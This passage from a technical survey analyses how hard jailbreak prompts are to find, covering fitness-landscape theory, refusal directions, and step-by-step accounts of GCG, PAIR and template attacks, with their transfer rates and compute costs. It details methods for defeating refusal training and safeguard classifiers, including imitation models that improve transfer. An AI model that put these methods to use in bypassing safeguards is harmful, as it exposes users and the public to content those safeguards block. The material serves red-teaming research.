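yes-or-no queries. If *s* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that is 100 queries. If one fixed attack succeeds against 1% of the possible classifiers, the bound falls to 7. An attacker who knows the training data and every random choice made in training can rebuild the classifier and needs no queries at all.

Prompts that work on many models therefore undermine this kind of protection. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 10,329 adversarial prompts on 20 open models. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether harmless prompts with similar representations in one model also had similar representations in the other. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks, but no very similar pair shared only a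 few.

An attacker can also train a model to be more similar to the target. Angell, Brinkmann and He trained open models to imitate the targets' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in some of the imitating models' own refusals to preserve their safety training. Attacks developed on the imitating models then worked better against the targets. The training used none of the targets' answers to harmful requests, so a provider that watched only for such requests would have seen nothing suspicious. However, the targets were open models without the additional classifiers that guard some commercial services.

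The copy doesn't have to be exact. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), attacks chosen on one open model had success rates of 83% to 91% on five others. Suppose an attacker has also prepared 100 prompts offline, and at least one of them works on the target. By Doerr's analysis, an attacker who tries them in random order needs at most 50.5 queries on average to find one that works, however many possible prompts there are. A provider that banned accounts after 50 failures would stop this attacker's first account at most half the time.

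## The shape of the search landscape

Even an attacker who can search a copy of the model without limits may fail to find an adversarial prompt. How hard the search is depends on how the score changes from one prompt to the next. It can be as easy as on the smooth hill or as hard as on Aldous's landscape.

### Plateaus, false optima and deceptive slopes

A landscape consists of a set of candidates, a score for each, and a rule that determines which candidates are neighbours, as in *Local optima networks and the performance of iterated local search* (2012). A candidate's neighbours make up its neighbourhood, which for a prompt might be every prompt that differs from it in one token.

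The 16 strings of four bits are few enough to examine completely. Let two strings be neighbours if they differ in one bit, and let the score depend only on the number of 1s. In each of these four landscapes, the best string is 1111:

| Landscape | Score with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 ones | False optima | Fitness-distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Plateau | 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 11 | −0.52 |
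| Rugged | 2, 1, 4, 3, 6 | 7 | −0.71 |
| Deceptive | 3, 2, 1, 0, 4 | 1 | 0.34 |

A false optimum is a local optimum other than the best string. In the second landscape, every string with at most two 1s is a false optimum, because all its neighbours have the same score as it does. Connected strings with equal scores form a plateau, where a searcher has no reason to prefer any direction. A landscape is rugged if the score keeps rising and falling between neighbours, so that it has many false optima. In the third landscape, for example, 0011 is a false optimum because it scores 4 and all its neighbours score 1 or 3. The last landscape has only one false optimum, 0000, but its slope is deceptive. From 0011, every improvement removes a 1, so the search ends at 0000.

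Fitness-distance correlation is the correlation, over all strings, between a string's score and its distance from the best string. *Deceptiveness and Neutrality* (2009) classifies a landscape as easy if this correlation is −0.15 or below, deceptive if it is 0.15 or above, and hard if it is in between. *Human search in a fitness landscape* (2019) credits these three classes to Jones and Forrest.

The measure can mislead. By this measure, the rugged landscape is easy, although a searcher who changes one bit at a time can reach 1111 only from the four strings next to it. If the searcher may change two bits at once, all seven false optima disappear. The plateau also counts as easy, but only because the strings are so short. With 20 bits, its correlation is −0.004. Calculating the correlation also requires knowing the best string.

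### How interactions create false optima

In the late 1980s, Kauffman, Levin and Weinberger proposed a model of genomes in which one number, *K*, controls how rugged the fitness landscape is (*On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, 2025). Each genome is a string of *N* bits. Each bit makes a contribution that depends on its own value and on the values of *K* other bits, and the genome's score is the average contribution. The model draws every possible contribution at random between 0 and 1.

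With *K* = 0, changing one bit doesn't affect the others' contributions. A searcher can set each bit to its better value in any order, so there is only one local optimum. With two bits and *K* = 1, the contributions might look like this:

| String | First bit's contribution | Second bit's contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| 01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
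| 11 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |

If 11 is the best two-bit string but 01 and 10 both score lower than 00, a search that changes one bit at a time and accepts only improvements will get stuck at 00. Something similar can happen in a prompt if two words help only when both are present.

When *K* reaches its maximum of *N* − 1, changing one bit gives every bit a new random contribution to the score, so neighbouring strings have independent scores. Each string then has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of scoring higher than all *N* of its neighbours, so the expected number of local optima is 2ᴺ/(*N* + 1), or about 50,000 for 20 bits. When *K* is small, according to *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007), the highest local optima share many bits, so finding one good string helps in finding others.

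The ruggedness of the search landscape can't be inferred from a language model's architecture. A transformer's attention layers let tokens affect one another throughout the prompt, which might suggest a very large *K*. But the NK model draws contributions at random, while replacing a word with a synonym often barely changes a language model's output.

### The overlap gap property

A landscape can have many false optima and still be easy for an algorithm that doesn't climb step by step. *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) describes a feature of landscapes that prevents a much broader class of algorithms from succeeding.

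A candidate counts as near-optimal if its score is within a chosen margin of the best possible score. The problem has the overlap gap property if there are two distances, ν₁ < ν₂, such that any two near-optimal candidates are either at most ν₁ apart or at least ν₂ apart.

One of Gamarnik's examples is number partitioning, the task of splitting *N* random weights into two groups whose totals are as equal as possible. Suppose a split counts as near-optimal if the difference between its totals is below a threshold that a random split meets with probability 2^(−0.9*N*). There are 2^*N* splits, so about 2^(0.1*N*) of them are near-optimal.

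Now count the pairs of splits that place a share *x* of the weights differently. There are roughly 2 to the power *N*(1 + *H*(*x*)), where

*H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*).

Both splits in a pair are near-optimal with probability of about 2 to the power −1.8*N*. The expected number of near-optimal pairs is therefore about 2 to the power

*N*(*H*(*x*) − 0.8).

For *x* below about 24%, *H*(*x*) is less than 0.8, and the number shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. Two different near-optimal splits must therefore place at least about 24% of the weights differently, counting a swap of the two groups as no change.

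This gap defeats stable algorithms, meaning those whose answer changes only a little when the problem changes a little. Suppose the answers are strings of 1,000 bits. We run a stable algorithm on a problem, change a small part of the problem, run it again, and repeat until we have replaced the whole problem. Suppose the gap holds across the whole series, so that every near-optimal answer to any of these problems differs from the algorithm's first answer by at most 100 bits or at least 300. The last problem is unrelated to the first, and its near-optimal answers all differ from the first answer by at least 300 bits. If the algorithm's answers were all near-optimal, their distance from the first answer would have to jump from at most 100 bits to at least 300 in a single step. An algorithm that changes at most 50 bits per step can't do that, so at least one of its answers is not near-optimal.

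The argument covers local algorithms, which decide each part of the answer from its immediate surroundings, and approximate message passing, in which the parts repeatedly exchange estimates. It also covers algorithms that compute the answer with low-degree polynomials, where the degree can be as high as about *N*/log *N* for several problems. These limits don't depend on P and NP being different, and the refutation of ETH doesn't affect them.

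Gamarnik lists ten random problems with the property. In the three below, there is a wide gap between the solutions that exist and those that known fast algorithms find:

| Random problem | What exists | What fast algorithms find |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group of mutual acquaintances among *N* people, if half of all pairs know each other | about 2 log₂ *N* people | about log₂ *N* people |
| Number partitioning | a difference of about √*N* × 2⁻ᴺ | a difference of about √*N* × exp(−*c* log₂² *N*) |
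| *K*-SAT with large *K* | solutions up to about 2ᴷ ln 2 clauses per variable | solutions up to about (2ᴷ/*K*) ln *K* clauses per variable |

Comparing only two groups of acquaintances at a time reveals a gap above about 1.71 log₂ *N* people. For the closely related problem of finding large sets of points with no connections between them, mathematicians compared many solutions at once and extended the limit down to what fast algorithms achieve. The simple method that gets that far is online, meaning that it decides about each point as it arrives, and it is not stable. *Optimal Hardness of Online Algorithms for Large Common Induced Subgraphs* (2026) reports a proof by Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Warnke that a natural class of online algorithms can't do better either.

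In 1976, Richard Karp asked for a fast way to find groups of acquaintances larger than log₂ *N* by some fixed percentage. *Cliques, Quasi-Cliques, and Bicliques in Random Graphs* (2026) describes the problem as still open, with exhaustive search the best known method. There has been more progress on whether solutions exist. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (2026) is about OpenAI's 2026 proof that random *K*-SAT has a sharp limit on clauses per variable for every clause size. Mathematicians had previously proved this only for large clause sizes. The new theorem doesn't provide a faster way to find solutions.

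### Easy problems that have the gap

Some problems with an overlap gap are easy. Random XOR-SAT has the gap, and each of its clauses is an equation such as *a* + *b* + *c* = 1, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, solves it quickly. Changing one equation can change much of the answer, so elimination isn't stable and the limits on stable algorithms don't apply to it. *Contested Cluster Selectors* (2026) describes elimination as a global method of high degree, so the low-degree limits don't apply either.

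Li and Schramm then found a counterexample without the algebraic structure that could let researchers dismiss XOR-SAT as a special case. It is the problem of finding the shortest path between two points in a sparse random network. If some of the network's connections change, the new shortest path is usually either identical to the old one or shares little with it. Stable algorithms therefore can't find shortest paths reliably, but textbook methods find them quickly.

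In *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem*, Koehler and Shin (2025) showed that the gap disappears if the task is to find the shortest paths from one point to all the others. The candidates are then trees instead of single paths, and local search works. The best tree contains the single path that was originally sought. So whether a task has a gap can depend on how the searcher describes the candidates. Attackers also have this choice, since they can search over tokens, whole rewordings or combinations of known building blocks.

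In 2026, researchers were still working out what a gap implies. *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) concludes that shortest paths are a counterexample to any general rule that a gap means hardness, though a gap can still matter for particular algorithms and problems. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) proves a limit on stable algorithms without using a gap.

The perceptron also shows that typical solutions can be a poor guide to how hard a search is. The task is to choose *N* signs, each +1 or −1, so that *M* random weighted sums of them are all positive. Solutions probably exist until *M* reaches about 0.83*N*. An algorithm by Kim and Roche finds solutions, as *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) points out, and Gamarnik puts its range at *M* below 0.005*N*. Physicists inferred that no efficient algorithm could find any,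 because they believed that nearly all solutions are isolated from one another. But algorithms don't pick solutions uniformly at random, so they can find the rare ones that aren't isolated. Likewise, an attacker needs only one successful prompt, which may be very atypical.

No one has proved an overlap gap for prompt search on a trained language model. The proofs above rely on problems drawn from simple distributions, and trained weights have no comparable description. Even such a proof might not cover GCG, because a small change in the weights could abruptly change which tokens it chooses and lead it to a completely different suffix.

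### Random networks and continuous inputs

Theorists have proved that adversarial inputs can be very easy to find for neural networks with random weights. Daniely and Shacham (2020) showed in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* that gradient descent finds small changes to the input that flip the output's sign. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that a single step of gradient descent is enough.

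Their network takes a list of *d* numbers *x*, of length √*d*, and returns one number *f*(*x*), typically about 1 in size. The slope of *f* in its steepest direction is also about 1. If the output is 1, a step of length 2 straight downhill should bring it to about −1, provided the slope stays roughly constant along the way. With *d* = 10,000, the input has length 100, so the step changes it by only 2%. The hard part of the proof is showing that the slope changes little enough. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) extended the result to networks of any width and a broad class of activation functions, the rules that turn a unit's input into its output.

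An attacker can't take such a small step in a prompt, because replacing one token with another often moves the input so far that the slope no longer predicts the result, so GCG has to test the tokens it shortlists. The goal is also harder than flipping one sign, since a useful harmful reply requires many suitable tokens in a row.

Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets*, prove that restricting the inputs to a random one-layer network can make a real difference to how hard it is to find two that give the same output. The network multiplies *n* inputs by a matrix with *m* rows, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then applies an activation function to each result. With continuous inputs, linear algebra gives a direction that the matrix sends to zero, and moving the input along it leaves the output unchanged. With inputs restricted to +1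 and −1, the difficulty depends on the activation function. If the function is constant above a low enough threshold, and *m* is small enough compared with *n*, a simple algorithm finds two inputs whose results are all above the threshold, so their outputs match.

Benedetti and colleagues also studied an activation function that switches sign at many random points across a wide range. With it, pairs of matching inputs that differ in many places have an overlap gap, and any online algorithm's chance of finding such a pair falls exponentially with *n*. An online algorithm fixes the input one number at a time and can't revise it. GCG keeps revising its suffix and can use all the weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. They conjecture that the problem is hard for every efficient algorithm when *m* is close enough to *n*. However, a pair of inputs with the same output isn't a jailbreak, and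 language models don't use activation functions like this one.

Training doesn't always flatten the slopes that make random networks fragile, though in principle it could. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that for some simple kinds of data, ordinary training leads two-layer networks to solutions that classify new examples well but can be fooled by small changes to the input. The proof does not cover transformers with refusal training.

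### Refusal directions

The clearest evidence about real chat models comes from inside the network. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues recorded the internal activations of 13 open chat models as they read harmful and harmless instructions. At a chosen point in each network, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *r*. They then removed this direction from every activation *x* as the model ran:

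*x* − (*r* · *x*) *r*

Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In one model, adversarial suffixes weakened the signal along this direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues revised this account in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). They used gradients to search for directions and found several that control refusal, including some that work largely independently of one another. They also found cones of such directions spanning several dimensions.

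A safeguard that depends on so few dimensions can be bypassed in a great many ways. Suppose an activation has 4,096 components, the model refuses when the component along *r* is above 3, and a harmful request gives 5. The attacker can use any activation whose component along *r* is below 3, whatever its values in the other 4,095 dimensions. If the effects of tokens roughly add up, a suffix of 20 tokens that each lower the component by 0.15 brings it down to 2. Many different suffixes could do this, and the attacker could build one token by token, as on the smooth hill.

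The search is harder if several directions can each trigger a refusal. With five such directions, if 10% of rewordings get past each one independently, only one rewording in 100,000 gets past all five. But an attacker who can see progress on each direction, and change one without disturbing the others, needs about ten tries per direction, or 50 in all. To make this kind of search take many more tries, the safeguard would have to use many more directions or hide the attacker's progress.

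The argument still has a gap between activations and prompts. Prompts can produce only some activations, and a prompt that lowers the refusal signal may also lose the meaning of the request. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction by editing the network, which an attacker with only a chat window can't do. The finding also doesn't apply directly to the separate classifiers that guard some commercial services.

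*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives related evidence for models that fill in a whole reply over repeated passes instead of writing it token by token. At the first pass, a single direction separated harmful requests from safe ones. In LLaDA-8B, the squared distance between the two group averages was 33 times the sum of the groups' variances. The test used only 50 prompts per category and chose the direction that separated them best, which tends to exaggerate the separation. It also measured whether the model distinguishes harmful requests from safe ones, not how hard it is to find a prompt that gets a harmful request answered.

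### Measurements in prompt space

Nobody appears to have published a count of local optima for jailbreak prompts on a real language model, or tested whether successful prompts form separate clusters. The spin-glass and barrier models of repeated sampling are based on an assumed landscape rather than a measured one. The success of GCG shows that the gradient is useful from some starting points, but not how many poor local optima there are.

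*Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) reports that prompts found by GCG are more sensitive than ordinary prompts to small random changes in their embeddings, averaged over 100 prompts. Hughes and colleagues also found that prompts which had worked once usually failed when resubmitted. Both results fit a landscape in which GCG's successes are narrow peaks, although randomness in the replies could explain much of the second. Other attacks may find broader peaks, and the embedding test is indirect because users can't add noise to embeddings.

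*SAGE* (2026) measured ruggedness directly, but for prompts that help a model with ordinary tasks. It compared the accuracy of 58 to 96 prompts per task at different distances from each other, measured with a second model's embeddings. The standard measure of ruggedness gave spurious results because the prompts clustered by strategy and each strategy had its own typical accuracy, so the researchers switched to a method that compares pairs of prompts. The sample included only prompts that an optimiser had kept, which leaves out most of the landscape.

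Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, map the possible replies to a fixed prompt. They force the reply to begin with each of several first tokens and sample what follows. Prompts that seemed to get safe replies often had risky first tokens that the model rarely produced. This method shows how close a prompt is to working even when every ordinary reply is judged a failure. It could therefore supply a more informative score, but it doesn't show which neighbouring prompt would do better.

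To measure clusters among successful suffixes, researchers would have to test whether they can get from one to another in small changes, with every suffix along the way still working. Counting the tokens that differ would not be enough, because two random suffixes of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 almost never share a token in the same position. Successful suffixes found independently would therefore look far apart even if no barriers separated them.

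## Gradient-guided and gradient-free attacks compared

Nobody has mapped the landscape of a real chat model, so most evidence about how hard adversarial prompts are to find comes from running search algorithms and counting their successes. An algorithm may fail because the model is robust or because the algorithm is bad at searching.

### Weak attacks or robust models?

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested two text attacks, ARCA and GBDA. Each could change 30 tokens of a conversation and succeeded if the model produced a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. In the easier of two set-ups, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which has no safety training, but only 8% of the time on Vicuna, an aligned chat model. GBDA succeeded 1% of the time on Vicuna.

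The researchers built test cases with guaranteed solutions to find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak. These cases relied on words that almost determine what comes next. For example, GPT-2 nearly always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but a closing bracket becomes likely if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [". The researchers took many snippets from Wikipedia, put up to a million different contexts in front of each, and selected the rarest next token that resulted. An attack passed the test if it found any context that produced the same token.

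ARCA passed 11% of these tests and GBDA 3%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA passed only 31% and GBDA less than 10%. Their failure on Vicuna was therefore not evidence that Vicuna was robust.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept images as well as text. An image is a grid of numbers that an attacker can adjust by small amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works. Each step computes how the loss responds to each pixel and changes every pixel slightly to reduce the loss. The attack ran for up to 500 steps and succeeded every time on all four models tested. Mini GPT-4, one of the four, feeds images into Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights, so plenty of inputs to Vicuna still lead to toxic output despite its safety training.

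Those inputs might still have had no equivalent in text, because an image can feed the model vectors that match no token, like the continuous inputs in Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem. Carlini and colleagues could only conjecture that a better text attack would also succeed.

### How GCG chooses tokens

Later that year, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a better attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It starts from a meaningless suffix and changes one token at a time to lower the loss *L* on a compliant opening.

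With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 2 million possible single-token changes, far too many to test at every step. GCG uses derivatives to decide which ones are worth testing. A language model looks up an embedding vector for each token it reads. One can write this lookup as a weighted sum over the whole vocabulary, with a weight of 1 on the chosen token and 0 on every other token. The weights can then vary continuously, at least on paper, and the loss has a derivative with respect to each of them. Let *g*(*i*, *v*) be the derivative for token *v* at position *i*. Replacing token *a* with token *b* at that position lowers one weight from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

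*g*(*i*, *b*) − *g*(*i*, *a*).

A single backward pass through the network gives all 2 million derivatives, for about the price of two or three ordinary passes. Each step of GCG then works as follows:

1. Compute the derivatives for the current suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the largest estimated reductions in the loss. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random and run the model on each to get its true loss.
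4. Adopt the swap with the lowest true loss, and repeat the whole procedure 500 times.

GCG adopts the best of the 512 swaps it tests even if that swap makes the suffix worse, so it can sometimes escape a local optimum that would trap a search that accepts only improvements.

The third step is necessary because a whole-token swap is too large a change for the slope to predict reliably. Suppose that the loss at a share *t* of the way from the old embedding to the new one is

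3 − 2*t* + 4*t*².

The slope at the start is −2, so the estimated loss after the swap is 1, down from 3. The swap actually raises the loss to 5. The lowest point on the line is a quarter of the way along, where the loss is 2.75, but no token has that embedding. Someone attacking through an image could stop there. GBDA has a related problem because it searches over blends of tokens, and a good blend may have no good token near it.

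The estimates also assume that the other 19 tokens stay the same, so they can't reveal two tokens that help only in combination.

Even so, GCG did much better than its predecessors. In the hardest test, the attacker had to make the model output an exact harmful string, with an average length of 16 tokens:

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% |

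AutoPrompt, an older method, also uses gradients to shortlist tokens and had the same number of candidates per step as GCG. The main difference is that AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there, whereas GCG spreads its candidates over the whole suffix.

Zou and colleagues also optimised a universal suffix for Llama-2 on 25 harmful requests, and it worked on 84% of 100 new ones. Optimising a separate suffix for each request worked on only 56%, although a suffix that has to work for just one request should be easier to find. One possible reason is that the universal search tested each candidate on up to 25 requests, so each step used more computation and produced more information.

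A broader search can also succeed more often than a deeper one. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (*Breadth Beats Depth*, 2026) spread a budget of 500 GCG updates over ten short runs and continued only the four most promising suffixes, which raised the success rate on Llama-2 from 43.7% to 78.7%.

Searching for adversarial text still takes more computation than searching for adversarial images. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) compared the two on Chameleon-7B, a model that converts each image into 1,024 tokens. Successful text and image attacks both took about 100 steps, but the text attacks used about 2.7 times as much computation. Each step of an image attack needs one forward and one backward pass, while GCG, the text attack, needs a forward pass for every candidate it tests.

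### Better algorithms against the same models

Attacks in the GCG family may still miss many adversarial prompts that would work. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents read the code and results of 33 earlier attacks, then wrote, tested and revised new search algorithms without human help. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 unseen requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best earlier attack got the model to label 47.5% as safe. The agents' best algorithm raised this to 80% with the same computing budget.

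The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions planted in the data it reads. An algorithm written by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on all of the test instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier attack, even after that attack's settings were tuned automatically. The agents made most of their progress by recombining and tuning parts of the earlier attacks, and had few new ideas. Yet testing the safeguard model with each of the 33 published attacks separately would have found none that got past it on even half of the requests.

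The algorithm that broke Meta-SecAlign was developed on a simpler task, in which a 15-token string had to make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. As in the 2023 test cases, a solution is known to exist, because the attacker can tell the model to repeat the ten tokens. GPT-5.5 was the only agent in *Claudini* to find this solution.

A person who knows what instructions do would probably think of it quickly. The derivatives of the loss don't provide that knowledge. But language models have learned a great deal about instructions from their training text, and some attacks use a language model to do the search.

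### Search by rewriting

A rewriting attack needs two language models, the target and an attacker. PAIR, a widely used version, works with decision-only access. Its attacker model reads the harmful goal, the current prompt, the target's reply and the judge's verdict, then writes a new prompt. The program submits it and repeats the cycle until the judge reports a success or the budget runs out.

If the attacker can also see the target's loss, the search gets more informative feedback. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* describes an attack that uses three language models. One writes prompts from a set of reasoning instructions, another works out how to reduce the loss further, and a third uses this feedback to improve the next round of prompts. The attack is still gradient-free because it needs the loss but not its derivatives.

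The main advantage of these methods is that a language model already assigns higher probability to plausible prompts. If the attacker model in effect chooses between 20 sensible tokens at each of 20 positions, the search has about 10²⁶ candidates instead of 10¹⁰⁰. Successful prompts can also be more common among these candidates, as the rewordings that Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested on Phi-4 suggest. The attacker model can also replace the entire prompt in one step, whereas GCG would need many swaps to get from one sentence to another, and most of the intermediate strings would be gibberish.

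Zou and colleagues found that rewording a request could succeed where GCG alone had failed. When their suffixes didn't work for some requests to GPT-3.5, one of the researchers reworded those requests, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then worked.

An attack that uses a language model to rewrite prompts may miss weaknesses that lie outside ordinary language, because a model that writes plausible English will almost never generate the strange strings that GCG finds.

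### Comparing attacks by computation

Counting queries is a poor way to compare these methods, because one step of GCG takes far more computation than one rewrite. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts arithmetic operations instead. Running a model with *N* parameters on *L* tokens takes about 2*NL* operations, so running a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 tokens takes about 1.4 trillion operations, or 1.4 TFLOPs.

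They compared three attacks:

- GCG, with 128 candidates per step instead of the usual 512. They count the derivatives as three forward passes, so each step costs about 131 passes, plus one reply and one verdict from the judge.
- PAIR, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the attacker. Each step costs one rewrite, one reply and one verdict.
- A template attack called JailBroken, which wraps the request in one of eight ready-made disguises, chosen at random. Each step costs only a reply and a verdict.

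Each attack had up to ten steps per request on the 200 requests in this version of HarmBench. The researchers then calculated how much computation an attack had used per request, on average, by the time it had succeeded on half of them. The table gives this figure in TFLOPs for three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets:

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
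|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| 3 billion parameters | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| 7 billion parameters | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |

On the largest of the three models, GCG needed about ten times as much computation as PAIR and 18 times as much as the templates. Templates also needed the least computation on all six other models that Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked directly.

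GCG needed 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, while templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger Qwen2.5 models are more resistant to GCG. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much compute, and part of the increase would have happened even if resistance had not changed. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence for their conclusion.

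None of these attacks takes much compute. Ten steps of GCG on all 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request, depending on the target model's size. PAIR and the templates took 9 to 18 seconds per request.

### What the comparison leaves out

Ten steps is a very short run for GCG. With 128 candidates per step, a ten-step run tests 1,280 candidates, compared with 256,000 in the standard attack. *SlotGCG* (2026) reports that successful GCG runs took an average of 25 steps on Mistral-7B and 142 on Llama-2-13B. Choosing better places in the prompt for the adversarial tokens reduced these averages to 19 and 38.

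The cap doesn't affect the figure of 400 TFLOPs, because GCG had succeeded on half the requests by then. It does lower GCG's final success rates, and on two of the models GCG never reached 50%. Ten steps are also too few to show which method would do best on the hardest requests with a large budget. GCG can keep improving a suffix for hundreds of steps, while an attack with eight templates soon runs out of new prompts and then depends on randomness in the replies.

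The compute figure for the template attack, 23 TFLOPs, also excludes the work of inventing the templates. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that, if compute is counted this way, looking up a ready-made jailbreak in a table would take none. This may not matter to someone who already has the templates, but the figure understates how hard it is to find an adversarial prompt, because people had done most of the searching beforehand. The paper also argues that ready-made prompts are of limited value to an attacker, because developers will probably have patched newer models against them.

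PAIR may benefit from how success is judged. In the formulation at the start, the judge compares the reply with the original request. Ehghaghi and colleagues give their judge the rewritten prompt instead. In one of their examples, PAIR starts with a request for help with downloading pirated files undetected. By the tenth step, the prompt is a question about sharing open-source software, the target gives a harmless answer, and the judge counts this as a success. GCG can't benefit from this drift because it only adds a suffix to the original request. Ehghaghi and colleagues don't estimate how many of PAIR's successes are of this kind.

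The exact compute figures are also doubtful. At the paper's average text lengths, a single verdict from the judge would take about 30 TFLOPs, more than the 23 TFLOPs reported for the whole template attack. The ranking of the three attacks by compute is probably right, because GCG does much more computation per step, but the ratios may be wrong.

Which attacks work best can also depend on what the safety training covered. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training on adversarial prompts written in ordinary language. The extra training cut PAIR's success rate within ten steps from 98% to 75% and the templates' success rate from 86% to 83%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers suggest that GCG's odd strings lie outside what the training covered. That would explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model more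 vulnerable to it.

### A fitted curve for success against computation

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also compare attacks by computation and get a similar ranking. They tested four kinds of attack on models of several families and sizes:

- optimisation-based attacks
- prompts that a language model repeatedly refines
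- sampling many prompts and selecting the best
- genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine the better prompts

For each, they fitted a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. In its simplest form, this is

*S*(*C*) = *a* (1 − exp(−*C*/*c*)),

where *C* is the computation spent, *S* is the success score, *a* is the ceiling and *c* sets how quickly the attack approaches it. With *a* = 90% and *c* = 20 TFLOPs, for example, the score is 57% after 20 TFLOPs, 78% after 40 and 89% after 100. An attack can therefore be better than another because it has a higher ceiling or because it rises faster, and the better choice may depend on the budget.

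Attacks that refine prompts by rewriting them tended to use computation most efficiently. To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared rewriting and optimisation updates from the same state of the search, and found that rewriting improved the prompt more effectively. Its advantage therefore goes beyond needing less computation per step. Rewriting also scored well on stealthiness.

The ceiling in such a fit is estimated from the budgets tested and may not be a real limit. Best-of-N curves kept rising over thousands of tries because harder requests need more tries to succeed, and the early part of such a curve can look as if it is levelling off.

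The computation an attack needs also varies with the request. Wang and colleagues found that misinformation was usually easier to elicit than other kinds of harmful content. For the version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed varied roughly fivefold across categories of harm, with harassment and cybercrime at opposite ends. They suspect that the safety training included many more examples of some harms than of others.

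### How often prompts transfer

Against a closed model, GCG depends on suffixes transferring from an open one. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and tested them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests. The suffixes worked on 34% of the requests to GPT-3.5, 35% of those to GPT-4 and none of those to Claude 2. Without a suffix, 2% of the requests worked on GPT-3.5 and 8% on GPT-4.

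An attacker who can try several suffixes on each request does better. When the collection also included suffixes optimised on a second family of models, at least one suffix worked on 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, 47% to GPT-4, and 2% to Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes transferred well to the GPT models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Angell, Brinkmann and He later found that prompts transfer better between similar models, which fits this explanation.

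Longer searches don't always produce suffixes that transfer better. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, the success rate on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the open models did not rise again. The later changes to the suffix probably exploited quirks of the open models that the commercial models didn't share.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured a much lower transfer rate. They optimised suffixes on one open model and tested them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The success rate rose over the first few steps and levelled off at 15%. They list the source model as Tulu3-8B-DPO in their method description, but as the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B in their results, including the table and figure. If it was Qwen2.5-0.5B, this was a weak test of transfer, because the source model was tiny and the search lasted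 only ten steps.

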